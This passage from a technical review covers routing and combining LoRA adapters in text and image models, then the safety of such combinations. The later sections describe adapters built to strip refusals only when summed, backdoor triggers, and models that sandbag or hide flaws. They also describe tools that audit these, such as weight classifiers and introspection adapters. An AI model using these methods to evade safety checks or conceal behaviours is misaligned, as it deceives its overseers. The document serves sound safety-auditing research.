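2. In the last layer, it measures the length of each adapter's contribution, B A h, where h is the layer's input for the last token of the prompt.
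3. It keeps the 20 adapters with the longest contributions and gives each a weight proportional to that length.
4. The model writes the answer with the weighted sum of those 20 adapters' outputs.

A second version of LoGo scores adapters by how concentrated their contributions are. The tests used a pool of 260 adapters for each of three base models. The table gives average scores for Llama-3.1-8B with the length-based version. Metrics differ between rows, so scores can only be compared within a row.

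| Tasks | No adapter | Top adapter only | 20 adapters, equal weights | LoGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning puzzles | 27.3 | 43.3 | 33.9 | 38.3 |
| Translation | 24.5 | 23.3 | 25.1 | 25.7 |
| Turning data into text | 46.4 | 40.7 | 48.4 | 50.2 |
| Factual questions | 40.4 | 40.2 | 42.6 | 44.0 |
| Whether one text implies another | 34.0 | 35.8 | 33.0 | 35.9 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that several adapters consistently beat one, but on the reasoning puzzles the top adapter alone did better than LoGo. On three of the other four groups, that single adapter did worse than no adapter. Part of the gain over the base model probably comes from learning the expected answer format. For example, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Base scored 0.0% on easy science questions without an adapter and 43.6% with LoGo, although the base model probably had the information to answer some of them.

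In a separate experiment, the wrong adapter could be worse than none. On GSM8K, the base model scored 3.8% alone and 14.6% with an adapter trained on GSM8K, but only 2.4% with a medical adapter and 1.4% with a creative writing adapter. On medical questions, the maths and writing adapters left the score close to the base model's 0.5%, so choosing either one mainly meant missing the gain from the medical adapter, which raised the score to 63.1%.

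LoGo's score measures how strongly an adapter acts, and a strong effect may be harmful. Lee and colleagues justify the score with a bound: to a first approximation, the model's error changes by at most the length of the adapter's contribution times the length of the error's gradient. The bound covers increases in error as well as decreases. In their tests, poorly trained adapters did tend to score lower, and adding them to the pool shifted the selection towards well-trained ones, from 57% to 80% on the reasoning puzzles. The adapter for the wrong Llama model might well have scored high because its weight change was unusually large.

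The first pass also takes about 0.005 seconds per adapter, so a pool of 260 adapters delays the first token by roughly 1.3 seconds. This delay adds less time per token when the answer is long.

*Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* selects adapters by measured performance instead. Its system, LoRAuter, keeps a small set of labelled examples for each of many tasks and finds the adapter that does best on each set. For each request, it finds the tasks with the most similar examples and combines their best adapters, giving more weight to closer matches. With 48 adapters, LoRAuter reached 101.2% of the score from always using the adapter trained for the task. On tasks that no adapter had trained on, it scored 5.2 points higher than the best earlier method. LoRAuter needs examples that resemble the requests, but a strong, harmful adapter would have to do well on those examples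 before the system used it.

### Choosing adapters for each token

A request to write a program that solves an equation may need one adapter for the code and another for the mathematics. *MoLoRA* (Shah and Wagle, 2026) describes a system that can choose different adapters for different tokens. A small network, the router, computes a score for each adapter from the current token's vector. The system keeps the adapters with the highest scores, turns those scores into weights with a softmax, and sums the adapters' weighted outputs.

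Some models don't need a router because text, image and sound tokens occupy separate ranges of the vocabulary, so a token's number determines its adapter. In a test of one layer with four kinds of token, this method took 1.43 milliseconds, while a system that ran the text once per adapter took 5.88 milliseconds.

Shah and Wagle trained four rank-32 adapters for Qwen3-1.7B on different kinds of reasoning and combined them with a router. They report that the small model beat the nearly five times larger Qwen3-8B on all four tests, by 14% on GSM8K, 8% on harder maths, 2.5% on reasoning puzzles and 2.1% on difficult science questions. The comparison favours the small model because its adapters had extra reasoning training and the larger model had none. The result shows that specialised training can make up for size on these tests, but not whether combining adapters helps.

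The router also did as well as assigning the best adapter to each subject by hand. That suggests it rarely made serious mistakes, but each test covers essentially one kind of problem, so one adapter for the whole answer would have been enough. The main argument for choosing an adapter per token is still the program that solves an equation, and these four tests don't cover that case.

A wrong choice at one token can also affect later tokens through the KV cache. After a few switches, the model uses a cache that no single adapter would have produced, as in the experiments with shared caches described earlier.

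### Questions that need two adapters at once

Some answers require combining knowledge from two adapters, so choosing adapters well is not enough. In the personnel department example, the hope was to combine an adapter containing information about whom an employee is married to with another containing information about where the spouse lives. Chen and colleagues, who gave that example, argue that such combinations will usually fail.

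Their proof concerns a simplified model with one layer. Suppose the first adapter stores the fact that Zint's spouse is Frosk, and the second that Frosk lives in Narik. The smallest weight change that stores a single fact has the form

weight change = (new answer − old answer) × keyᵀ / |key|²

where the key is the vector that the model computes for the question. The adapter acts in full when the input equals the key, and in proportion to the overlap otherwise. The question "Where does Zint's spouse live?" overlaps partly with "Zint's spouse" and partly with "Where does Frosk live?". If the overlaps were 0.6 and 0.3, the sum of the adapters would push the output towards 0.6 of "Frosk" plus 0.3 of "Narik". The answer is a mixture of the two names, because the single layer never looks up Frosk and then uses the result for a second lookup. Changing the adapters' weights alters the proportions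 of the mixture but doesn't add the missing step.

Real models have many layers and can write out intermediate results, so the proof doesn't settle what they will do. Chen and colleagues tested models with 3 to 70 billion weights on invented facts of this kind. They combined adapters by plain averaging and by Arrow, a method that picks adapters by comparing each token with the adapters' main input directions. With one adapter for marriages and one for places of residence, accuracy stayed below 10%. Asking the model to reason step by step helped little.

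Accuracy rose when the researchers added a third adapter, trained on the combined question itself. Even then, failures were common with small models and unfamiliar names. Results were best when real people were falsely paired with real cities, and worst when both names and places were made up. But training the third adapter requires the linked data, so it wouldn't help the personnel department, which isn't allowed to pool its records. These experiments tested newly learned facts. Skills that the base model already has in some form may combine more easily.

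### Several subjects in one picture

An image adapter often stores a single person, object or style, and users want to combine several in one picture. Adding the adapters' weight changes together causes two typical faults. In identity confusion, two people's features blend, or one person's features appear on both faces. In style bleeding, the look of one subject spreads to another. Both can happen because the merged weights act on the whole picture, so the adapter for one face also affects the other.

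*LILAC* (Lupaşcu, Ripa and colleagues, 2026) measured how much independently trained adapters for different people overlap. On a scale where 0 means no shared directions and 1 means complete overlap, the average was 0.106, about five times the 0.020 expected for random adapters of the same size. These adapters would therefore be likely to interfere with each other if added together.

LILAC avoids summing adapters by keeping only one active at a time. By default, it starts with a scene containing placeholder figures. It attaches the first person's adapter, replaces one figure and fixes the result. Then it removes that adapter, attaches the next and edits the picture again, using the existing scene to guide position, size and lighting, so three people take three passes. Lupaşcu and colleagues report a detection rate of 0.861 with ArcFace, a face-recognition model that checks whether the intended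 people appear. That score also depends on the image models they used, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of separating the adapters.

Because the adapters run in separate passes, their weights never mix, but each pass still edits a picture that the other adapters helped make. An ordinary image editor reprocesses the whole picture in every pass, degrading it slightly each time. Systems that store each subject on its own transparent layer can leave earlier subjects unchanged.

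Foteinopoulou, Budvytis and Liwicki (2025), in *LoRAtorio*, keep all the adapters in use but weight them differently in each part of the picture. At every denoising step, the system runs the base model and each adapted model separately. It divides their predictions into small patches and computes the cosine similarity between each adapted prediction and the base model's. The adapter that differs most from the base model in a patch gets the most weight there:

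weight of adapter i = exp(−cᵢ/τ) / sum over all adapters of exp(−cⱼ/τ)

Here c is the similarity and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. If two adapters have similarities of 0.70 and 0.95 in a patch, the first gets 92% of the weight when τ is 0.1 and 56% when τ is 1. The system lowers τ as the picture becomes clearer. Like LoGo, the method treats an adapter's large effect on the output as a sign of relevance. Foteinopoulou and colleagues support this by observing that an adapter's output stays closer to the base model's when the prompt describes something outside the adapter's training data.

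The comparison used CLIPScore, an automatic measure of how well a picture matches its prompt. Two earlier methods are Switch, which alternates between adapters from one denoising step to the next, and MultLFG, which combines the adapters' predictions.

| Method | 2 adapters | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 35.0 | 34.9 | 34.4 | 33.8 |
| Summed weight changes | 33.7 | 34.1 | 33.4 | 32.4 |
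| Switch | 35.4 | 35.1 | 34.5 | 33.5 |
| MultLFG | 36.6 | 36.1 | 36.2 | 35.9 |
| LoRAtorio | 35.2 | 36.4 | 37.1 | 36.6 |

Summing the adapters gave a lower CLIPScore than using none. CLIPScore mostly measures whether the things named in the prompt are present, so the base model can score well even when it generates the wrong person's face. Human ratings are a better guide to quality, and they showed a smaller difference between the leading methods. Judges rated how well the elements fitted together at 7.64 for LoRAtorio, 7.57 for Switch and 6.83 for the plain sum. Switch also uses only one adapter at a time and needs far fewer passes through the model than LoRAtorio.

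The gap widened when Foteinopoulou and colleagues loaded every adapter in the collection, including those irrelevant to the prompt. The plain sum produced incoherent pictures with an average CLIPScore of 27.2, while LoRAtorio, which used only the adapters that differed most from the base model, scored 35.9. However, the researchers gave LoRAtorio the number of subjects in each prompt, which helped it somewhat.

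## Safety of the combination and how it can be checked

Adding adapters can make a model lose its refusals as well as its skill at maths, and the loss of refusals is harder to notice because most users never ask for anything a model should refuse. Even a single adapter trained on harmless data can cause this loss. The most direct check is to test the exact combination that users will get. No test covers every prompt, so researchers have also looked for warning signs in the weights and have trained "introspection adapters", which make a model describe what it has learned. These did better than other tools in one large test, but they also often describe behaviours that the model doesn't have.

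### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in 2024 that fine-tuning a chat model on ordinary instruction data weakened its refusals, and that as few as ten deliberately harmful examples could undermine its safety training. Safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, so an adapter that learns to start every answer helpfully could plausibly undo much of it.

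Public adapters can make a model safer or riskier. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 fine-tuned versions of two chat models from the Hugging Face Hub, most of them made for purposes other than safety research. They gave each one 1,523 harmful prompts, had a judge model score its compliance from 1 to 5, and compared the average in each category of harm with the base model's. In one group of held-out adapters, about 65% of the results for Qwen3-14B and 54% of those for Gemma-3-12B had the most common label, which was almost certainly "largely unchanged". The rest had become safer or riskier. Many of these shifts may be small, because a change of 0.08 points was enough to count, and one answer moving from 1 to 3 would change the average by that much in a category with 25 prompts.

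Safety also depends on when the adapter's training stops. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained LoRA adapters for four chat models on five harmless datasets and tested them on 1,840 harmful questions after each of five passes through the data. Harmful answers generally became more common over the first two passes, then less common. By the end, the two eight-billion-weight models were about as safe as before training, and a four-billion-weight Qwen model that had started out fairly unsafe had improved. Only the smallest, a one-billion-weight Llama model, had become more harmful on average. Developers are most likely to use the last version because it usually does the task best.

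Other results conflict even for similar cases. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on school maths problems substantially weakened the safety of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although less than harmful data did. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tested this model with the same kind of problems. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), harmless LoRA training raised the refusal rate of a three-billion-weight Llama model from 82% to 95%. Differences in training length, questions and judges could explain much of this conflict. A developer can't tell whether an adapter is safe just from knowing that its training data was harmless.

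Some methods restrict the adapter so that the model keeps refusing harmful requests. SafeLoRA estimates which directions in the weights matter for safety by subtracting the weights of an unaligned model from those of its safety-trained version. If an adapter's change to a layer points too far from those directions, SafeLoRA keeps only the part that lies along them. For example, if the safety direction is (1, 0) and the adapter's change is (3, 4), the cosine similarity between them is 0.6. If the threshold is 0.7, the similarity is too low, and SafeLoRA would replace the change with (3, 0). This also removes whatever the 4 contributed to the task.

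A similar method, SaLoRA, raised the Llama model's refusal rate to 99% after training on harmless data. It was much less effective when 5% of the training data was harmful answers, with attacks succeeding 84% of the time on the Llama model and 88% on a Qwen model, compared with 94–96% for ordinary LoRA.

### Merging with an unsafe model

Hammoud and colleagues summed up the danger of merging in the title of their 2024 paper, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) cites it alongside other papers on merging and safety, many of which propose fixes.

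One such repair is *LED-Merging* (2025), which uses gradients to find the neurons that matter most to each model and tries to keep the models' changes to those neurons from conflicting. In its tests on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, a version of Llama 3 8B specialised in coding complied with 61.25% of requests, compared with 21.50% for the original safety-trained model. Merging the two with this method gave a rate of 14.75%, lower than either model's.

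The gains in safety came with a loss of skill, however. In a separate merge with a maths model, LED-Merging solved 52.39% of GSM8K problems, about the same as TIES (53.01%) and far more than plain task arithmetic (13.12%), but the maths model alone solved 79.00%. These figures come from the paper that proposed LED-Merging, so they are not independent, and a lower rate of harmful answers than the original model's could partly reflect a general loss of ability.

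Merging can weaken refusals even when no component has learned anything harmful. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes merging chat models with their pretrained versions, which had only been trained to predict text. As the share of the pretrained weights rose, scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell to about the pretrained models' level, roughly 43–60%. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, and Qwen-2.5-7B's stayed between 60% and 62%.

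The paper argues that such a merge is inherently at least as safe as the earlier model alone, which is already public. This may be true of hazardous knowledge, but it doesn't follow for behaviour. A model that only continues text is often a poor assistant, including for criminals. A merge that kept the chat model's ability to follow instructions but lost its refusals could be more dangerous than either component.

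*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that task arithmetic can also remove safety, because subtracting the change made by safety training can bring back an unaligned model. The survey also names SafeMERGE, which merges only selected layers to preserve safety. *AlignMerge* (2025) reports that some answers from ordinary merges stayed below the threshold of an automatic toxicity classifier but were well away from the safe model's answers by other measures. A test that counts only clearly toxic text would miss this drift.

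### Harmless parts with a harmful sum

Suppose a unit in an MLP block makes refusals less likely whenever its output is above zero. For one harmful request, the base weights contribute −1 to the unit and each of two adapters contributes 0.8.

| Adapters attached | Sum reaching the unit | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | 0 |
| First only | −0.2 | 0 |
| Second only | −0.2 | 0 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

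With either adapter alone, the unit's output is max(0, −1 + 0.8) = 0, the same as in the base model. With both, it is max(0, −1 + 0.8 + 0.8) = 0.6. Testing each adapter separately on this request would therefore not reveal the change. *Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) showed that adapters can be built to look harmless individually but remove a model's refusals when added together.

Testing every pair of adapters wouldn't show that all of them are safe together either. If the sum starts at −1 and three adapters each add 0.4, any two bring it to −0.2 and the output stays at 0, but all three bring it to 0.2.

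Testing every combination soon becomes impractical as the number of adapters grows. Twenty adapters form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs and 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 non-empty sets. Running Vishnubhotla and colleagues' 1,840 questions once on every pair would require about 350,000 answers, which is feasible, but running them on every set would require about 1.9 billion. This count assumes that each adapter is either absent or at full strength, but an operator can also vary the scales.

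Most operators need only a few of these sets, but systems that choose adapters for each request are harder to test. LoGo, described in the previous section, picks 20 adapters from a pool of 260, which allows more than 10^29 different sets, not counting the weights it assigns to them. An operator could instead limit the router to a short list of tested combinations, though this would make the system somewhat less flexible.

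### Testing what users will get

A useful test uses the same base version, adapters, scales, numerical precision, cache arrangement and sampling settings as the live service. Before paying for the test, the operator can rule out mismatched files with the kind of audit described in the previous section. Running the base model alone on the same questions then shows how much the adapters change its answers.

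The number of questions limits what the comparison can detect. If the base model complies with 5% of harmful requests and the combination with 8%, the difference is nearly four standard errors on a test with 1,840 questions, but less than one on a test with 100, where it could easily be chance.

The judge that labels answers as safe or unsafe can cause larger errors in safety results than the sample size. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained some models on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, and those models began answering harmful requests with a single letter or word. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. In Paul's experiment with steering directions, another version of Llama Guard marked 99.4% of the repetitive, nonsensical answers as unsafe, while GPT-4o judged none of 300 such answers harmful.

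Errors in the other direction, where the classifier misses a failure, matter more for safety. With Paul's most heavily trained harmful adapter, GPT-4o found three failures that Llama Guard had missed. In two of them, the model declined the request but then offered help that served the same purpose, much like the refusals that turned into compliance under SafeDecoding. In the third, it partly complied and gave usable content.

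Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the adapter's intended skill along with its safety. They also estimate how coherent the text is by how well GPT-2 predicts it. These measurements would show whether a high "harm" rate came from a broken model. They found that the choice of judge could also change the conclusion. A classifier that looks for harmful content and one that looks for compliance don't always agree, because a model can answer a dangerous question with safe, general information.

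Even a good test can miss a backdoor if none of its questions contains the trigger, so checks that don't depend on guessing the right prompt would be valuable.

### What the weights can reveal

An operator can examine an adapter's weights before running it. Paul tested whether the weight changes of 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct showed how he had trained them. For each layer, he measured the size of the change, how evenly its strength was spread over its singular directions, and how closely those directions matched the average of several normal adapters. A simple statistical classifier combined these measurements into one score.

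Paul reports the results as AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen altered adapter higher than a randomly chosen normal one. The classifier reached 1.00, compared with 0.5 for random guessing, and made no errors on the 11 adapters held back for testing. It also perfectly separated the adapters trained to prefer harmful answers from those trained to prefer unhelpful ones. Most of the information came from the directions of the changes, which agrees with Zhong and Raghunathan's earlier finding that the strongest directions in a weight change correspond to newly learned behaviours.

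The perfect scores come from test sets with only two to five adapters of each kind. They also held only for harmful and unhelpful adapters that Paul trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When he applied the classifier trained on DPO adapters to others he built from steering directions, the AUC was 0.00, meaning the classifier rated them all as more normal than every DPO adapter. Those steered adapters produced only nonsense, so it remains unclear whether a working adapter made by another method would also escape detection.

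The classifier's scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with harmful compliance across 24 adapters. Most of that correlation came from the gap between normal adapters, which scored near 0.001, and DPO adapters, which scored near 0.999. The adapters trained to be unhelpful scored as high as the harmful ones, although they complied with harmful requests only slightly more often than normal adapters. A high score meant that training had moved the adapter in an unusual direction, so the operator would still need to run the model to find out whether it was dangerous.

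Within the harmful group, the size of the weight change predicted the amount of harmful compliance almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of about 0.99. This finding is exploratory and comes from eight adapters. An operator who already knew how an adapter was trained might be able to estimate how harmful it is from the size of its weight change, without running it.

A sum of adapters differs even more from what Paul tested. He did not test adapters trained on a mixture of objectives, and he examined only one small base model. In the example with two adapters, whether the sum crosses zero also depends on the −1 from the base weights and on the user's request, and a check that measures only the adapters doesn't account for either.

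### How introspection adapters work

Asking a model whether it has hidden behaviours is easy but unreliable, especially if it was trained not to disclose them. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a single LoRA adapter to make many fine-tuned versions of one base model answer truthfully. Most of their experiments used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

1. They chose a behaviour, such as introducing errors when asked to fix spelling, and trained the base model to show it. They did this for 682 models in eight categories. Some models had hidden triggers, some played harmful or harmless roles, and some deliberately failed at certain subjects unless the prompt contained a password.
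2. For each model they paired general questions, such as whether it had any unusual characteristics, with first-person answers describing the known behaviour.
3. They attached the same new adapter to one model after another and trained it to produce the correct description. The base weights and the weights that produced the behaviour stayed frozen.
4. They held back a tenth of the behaviours for a second stage. A judge model scored the adapter's answers about these from 1 to 10, and DPO then trained the adapter to prefer accurate descriptions over invented ones.

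During the third step, a layer computes

output = W x + behaviour change × x + introspection change × x

and training adjusts only the introspection change. It minimises the average of −ln P(description), where P is the probability that this three-part model gives to the correct answer. The general questions don't reveal which behaviour a model has. With 100 models that each had a different behaviour, an adapter that always gave the same description would be right only 1% of the time, so it has to make use of differences between the models. Shenoy and colleagues also removed some obvious clues, for example by rewriting training answers that stated the behaviour outright.

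Applying the trained adapter to a new fine-tuned version of the same base model requires no further training. The table gives the adapter's results on models unlike those in its training set.

| Models tested | What the figure counts | With the adapter | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 in AuditBench | Investigations with a correct guess | 59% | 53% with the next-best tool |
| 9 trained to answer encrypted harmful requests | Runs with a correct guess | 57.8% | – |
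| 1 trained to exploit a reward model | Behaviours admitted, out of 52 | 16 | 2 without the adapter |
| 2 trained to sandbag | Answers that claim sandbagging | 33.0% | 15.8% for other models |
| 2 behaviours already in the base model | Answers that describe them | 8% and 10% | 22% and 26% if added later |

AuditBench is a collection of models that have hidden faults, such as excessive flattery or secret political loyalties, and were further trained not to admit them. An AI investigator used each auditing tool to make ten guesses about a model and succeeded if any guess was right. Among tools that directly read a model's internal activity, the best had a 44% success rate. Shenoy and colleagues chose the six training categories for this adapter because that version performed best overall, so its six-point lead over the next-best tool may be slightly overstated.

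For the nine models trained on encrypted requests, a second model condensed the adapter's many answers into five guesses. The adapter's answers showed that the models would comply with harmful requests but never mentioned the encryption. In the reward-model case, the answers included 16 separate habits but not the goal behind them, which was to get a high score. An auditor who corrected those 16 habits might leave the goal and the other 36 habits in place.

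Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, for example to hide a dangerous skill from a test. The two models came from an exercise by the UK AI Security Institute in which ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify such models reliably. The introspection adapter didn't describe their behaviour correctly. It usually repeated a pattern from its training set, claiming that the model would fail at some subject unless given a password. Shenoy and colleagues therefore counted any claim of deliberate underperformance, even if the details were wrong.

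At 33.0% against 15.8%, a claim of sandbagging is about 2.1 times as likely from these two models as from the comparison models. An auditor who initially put the probability that a model sandbags at 5% should raise it to about 10% after one such claim. Further answers from the same model add less evidence than independent ones would, because whatever caused one false claim could cause the next. All the comparison models had other faults, and Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless model of that size. They also acknowledge that the adapter may have reacted to some unrelated similarity between the sandbagging models and its training set. They used a version of the adapter trained with examples of sandbagging because it did better on these two models, which makes the result more favourable.

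The last row of the table covers behaviours that were present in the base model throughout the introspection adapter's training. For example, one model praised anything Anthropic's researchers wrote but behaved normally with everyone else. Neither of the two models tested had ever admitted its behaviour when asked directly, so a rate of 8% to 10% is an improvement. However, the adapter described the same behaviours about two and a half times as often when they were added after its training. The introspection adapter would therefore be less useful for finding a fault that came with the base model than for finding one that came with a downloaded adapter.

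Larger Qwen3 models did better in a simpler version of the experiment, where correct descriptions of new behaviours from familiar categories rose from 37.7% with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% with 14 billion. On AuditBench, however, the best average for the 14-billion-weight model was only about 10%.

### Where introspection adapters fail

An auditor also needs to know what the adapter outputs when it can't give a correct answer. Shenoy and colleagues found that it often reported nonexistent behaviours resembling its training examples, especially when they attached it to the original base model. Kutsyk and Zieliński (July 2026) measured this in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, using eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven of which had a hidden behaviour. They asked 100 questions five times each and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers was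 right.

The published introspection adapter always detected a model that inserted French phrases after a French cue, but it never detected one that switched entirely to French after a hidden code. The first model may have been in the adapter's own training set, which would make that success less impressive. Changing only the LoRA settings used to train that first model cut the success rate from nearly perfect to almost zero. An auditor who doesn't know how an adapter was trained would have trouble predicting whether the method will work on it.

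The failures were also misleading. On the two behaviours the adapter missed, at least 99% of its answers confidently described a different behaviour. Across all eight models, 59% of answers made the same kind of error.

Kutsyk and Zieliński propose a separate reporting adapter for each model. Their method, SAR, compares the model's internal activity on its fine-tuning data with its activity on ordinary prompts, then trains an adapter to keep the difference active while the model answers questions about itself. Training also discourages the model from performing the behaviour, for example by replying in French, instead of describing it. SAR's average success rate was 66%, compared with 39% for the introspection adapter, and it invented behaviours in 29% of answers. Its advantage may be smaller, because human or other independent ratings put the reduction in invented behaviours at a factor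 of 1.3 to 1.7 instead of 2. SAR also requires the fine-tuning data, which the publisher of a downloaded adapter may not have released.

In August, Yoshida and colleagues examined the more ordinary problem of unintended changes in safety. They trained introspection adapters on the measured safety shifts of most of their 213 public models. They then tested how well the adapters could identify whether other models had become safer or riskier in a given category of harm, and by how much. The table gives average scores out of 100, which combine accuracy with a measure that weights rare and common answers equally.

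| Method | New models, familiar categories | Familiar models, new categories | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest answer | 39.5 | 30.4 | 33.7 |
| Asking the model directly | 12.9 | 14.6 | 14.9 |
| Classifier reading internal activity | 48.5 | 54.1 | 36.8 |
| LoRA introspection adapter | 51.9 | 49.4 | 35.3 |
| DAIA | 52.1 | 52.3 | 41.3 |

When both the model and the category were new, the ordinary introspection adapter barely did better than always giving the most common answer. DAIA, Yoshida and colleagues' own design, takes the outputs of the base weights and the fine-tuning adapter as separate inputs. It did better, but a simple classifier beat it in the middle column. Introspection adapters can at least explain a change in words, and both versions were clearly better at this than the models were when asked directly.

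These results imply that self-report is weakest on a public adapter with an unplanned side effect in an area nobody thought to test, which is where an operator would most want to use it. Sums of several independently trained adapters could be even harder. None of the experiments above tested an introspection adapter on such a sum, though it would have the advantage of running on the actual combination rather than on its separate parts.

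### Whether a report speaks for the model without the adapter

The introspection adapter also changes the weights, so the model that writes the report differs from the one that users get. In the earlier example with only the first adapter attached, the sum reaching the unit was −0.2, so the output was 0. If the introspection adapter added 0.3, the unit would become active, and the report might describe a behaviour that appears only while the introspection adapter is attached. With both adapters from that example attached, a contribution of −0.7 from the introspection adapter would switch the unit off and could hide a real problem.

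A report can be correct about the model under audit without being true of the three-part model that writes it. Suppose the answer is "I add errors when I fix spelling". The three-part model might no longer do that, since nothing in step 3 trains it to keep the behaviour. The answer would still be correct about the model under audit, because the training labels describe the model before the introspection adapter was attached. It therefore makes more sense to treat the report as a measurement of the audited model than as the three-part model's description of itself. How far an auditor can trust it depends on how often the adapter's reports have been right about similar models.

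There is some evidence that the information is already in the model and the adapter only helps the model report it. Shenoy and colleagues found that a rank-1 adapter on a single layer of Qwen3-14B did 68.9% as well as a rank-16 adapter on all layers. Adding one fixed vector to the model's internal activity more than doubled the rate of correct reports. Changes this small could hardly contain descriptions of hundreds of separate behaviours. However, Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that their adapters achieve introspection in the strict sense of access to facts that the model couldn't get in other ways.

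Kutsyk and Zieliński checked whether SAR was just repeating the training data. They took five versions of the model that switches to French, saved at different points in one training run, and trained a reporting adapter for each from the same data. At most 8% of questions produced a correct report until the model had properly learned the behaviour, after which more than half did. Since all five adapters were trained on the same data, the reports must have depended on what each version had learned.

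To find the source of the judgement, Yoshida and colleagues took pairs of fine-tuned models, one safer and one riskier than the base, and copied internal values from one into the other while it was writing its answer. Copying the output of the base weights in the late MLP blocks changed the answer most. That output still depends on the fine-tuning adapter, which has already altered the inputs to those blocks. But with an ordinary introspection adapter, copying the fine-tuning adapter's own output had little effect and sometimes pushed the answer the wrong way. A correct report can therefore come from fairly indirect signs of what the fine-tuning changed.

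A model might predict its own behaviour by working out what it would reply and then describing that reply. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), which studies self-report without a separate adapter, calls this self-simulation. With an introspection adapter attached, the model would work out its reply using the altered weights, so any change the adapter made to its behaviour would carry over into the report.

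One way around this is to have the served model report on itself. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a rank-8 adapter to make decisions according to randomly generated preferences, but never trained it to describe those preferences. Late in training, its reports reached a faithfulness score of 0.83. Earlier in training, it made the decisions almost as well but did not report its preferences faithfully, so good performance did not show that its reports were accurate.

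The reporting adapter can also be attached only after the served model has written its answer, much like the activated adapters described earlier. Kutsyk and Zieliński mention a method of this kind called Split Personality Training, in which a second adapter reviews the finished answer and marks it pass or fail. The method detected 96% of cases in one auditing exercise. This kind of review covers text that the served model actually produced, but it can't reveal a behaviour that never appeared in that text.

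An auditor can also use the report to design a test and run it with the introspection adapter removed. This works best when the report includes the conditions that trigger the behaviour. One of Kutsyk and Zieliński's models had learned to add poisonous ingredients to fish recipes, and it also gave dangerous advice on other subjects when a prompt mentioned the sea. SAR elicited the statement that it liked "adding a dash of danger to my replies". An auditor with only that sentence could ask the served model hundreds of ordinary questions without mentioning the sea.
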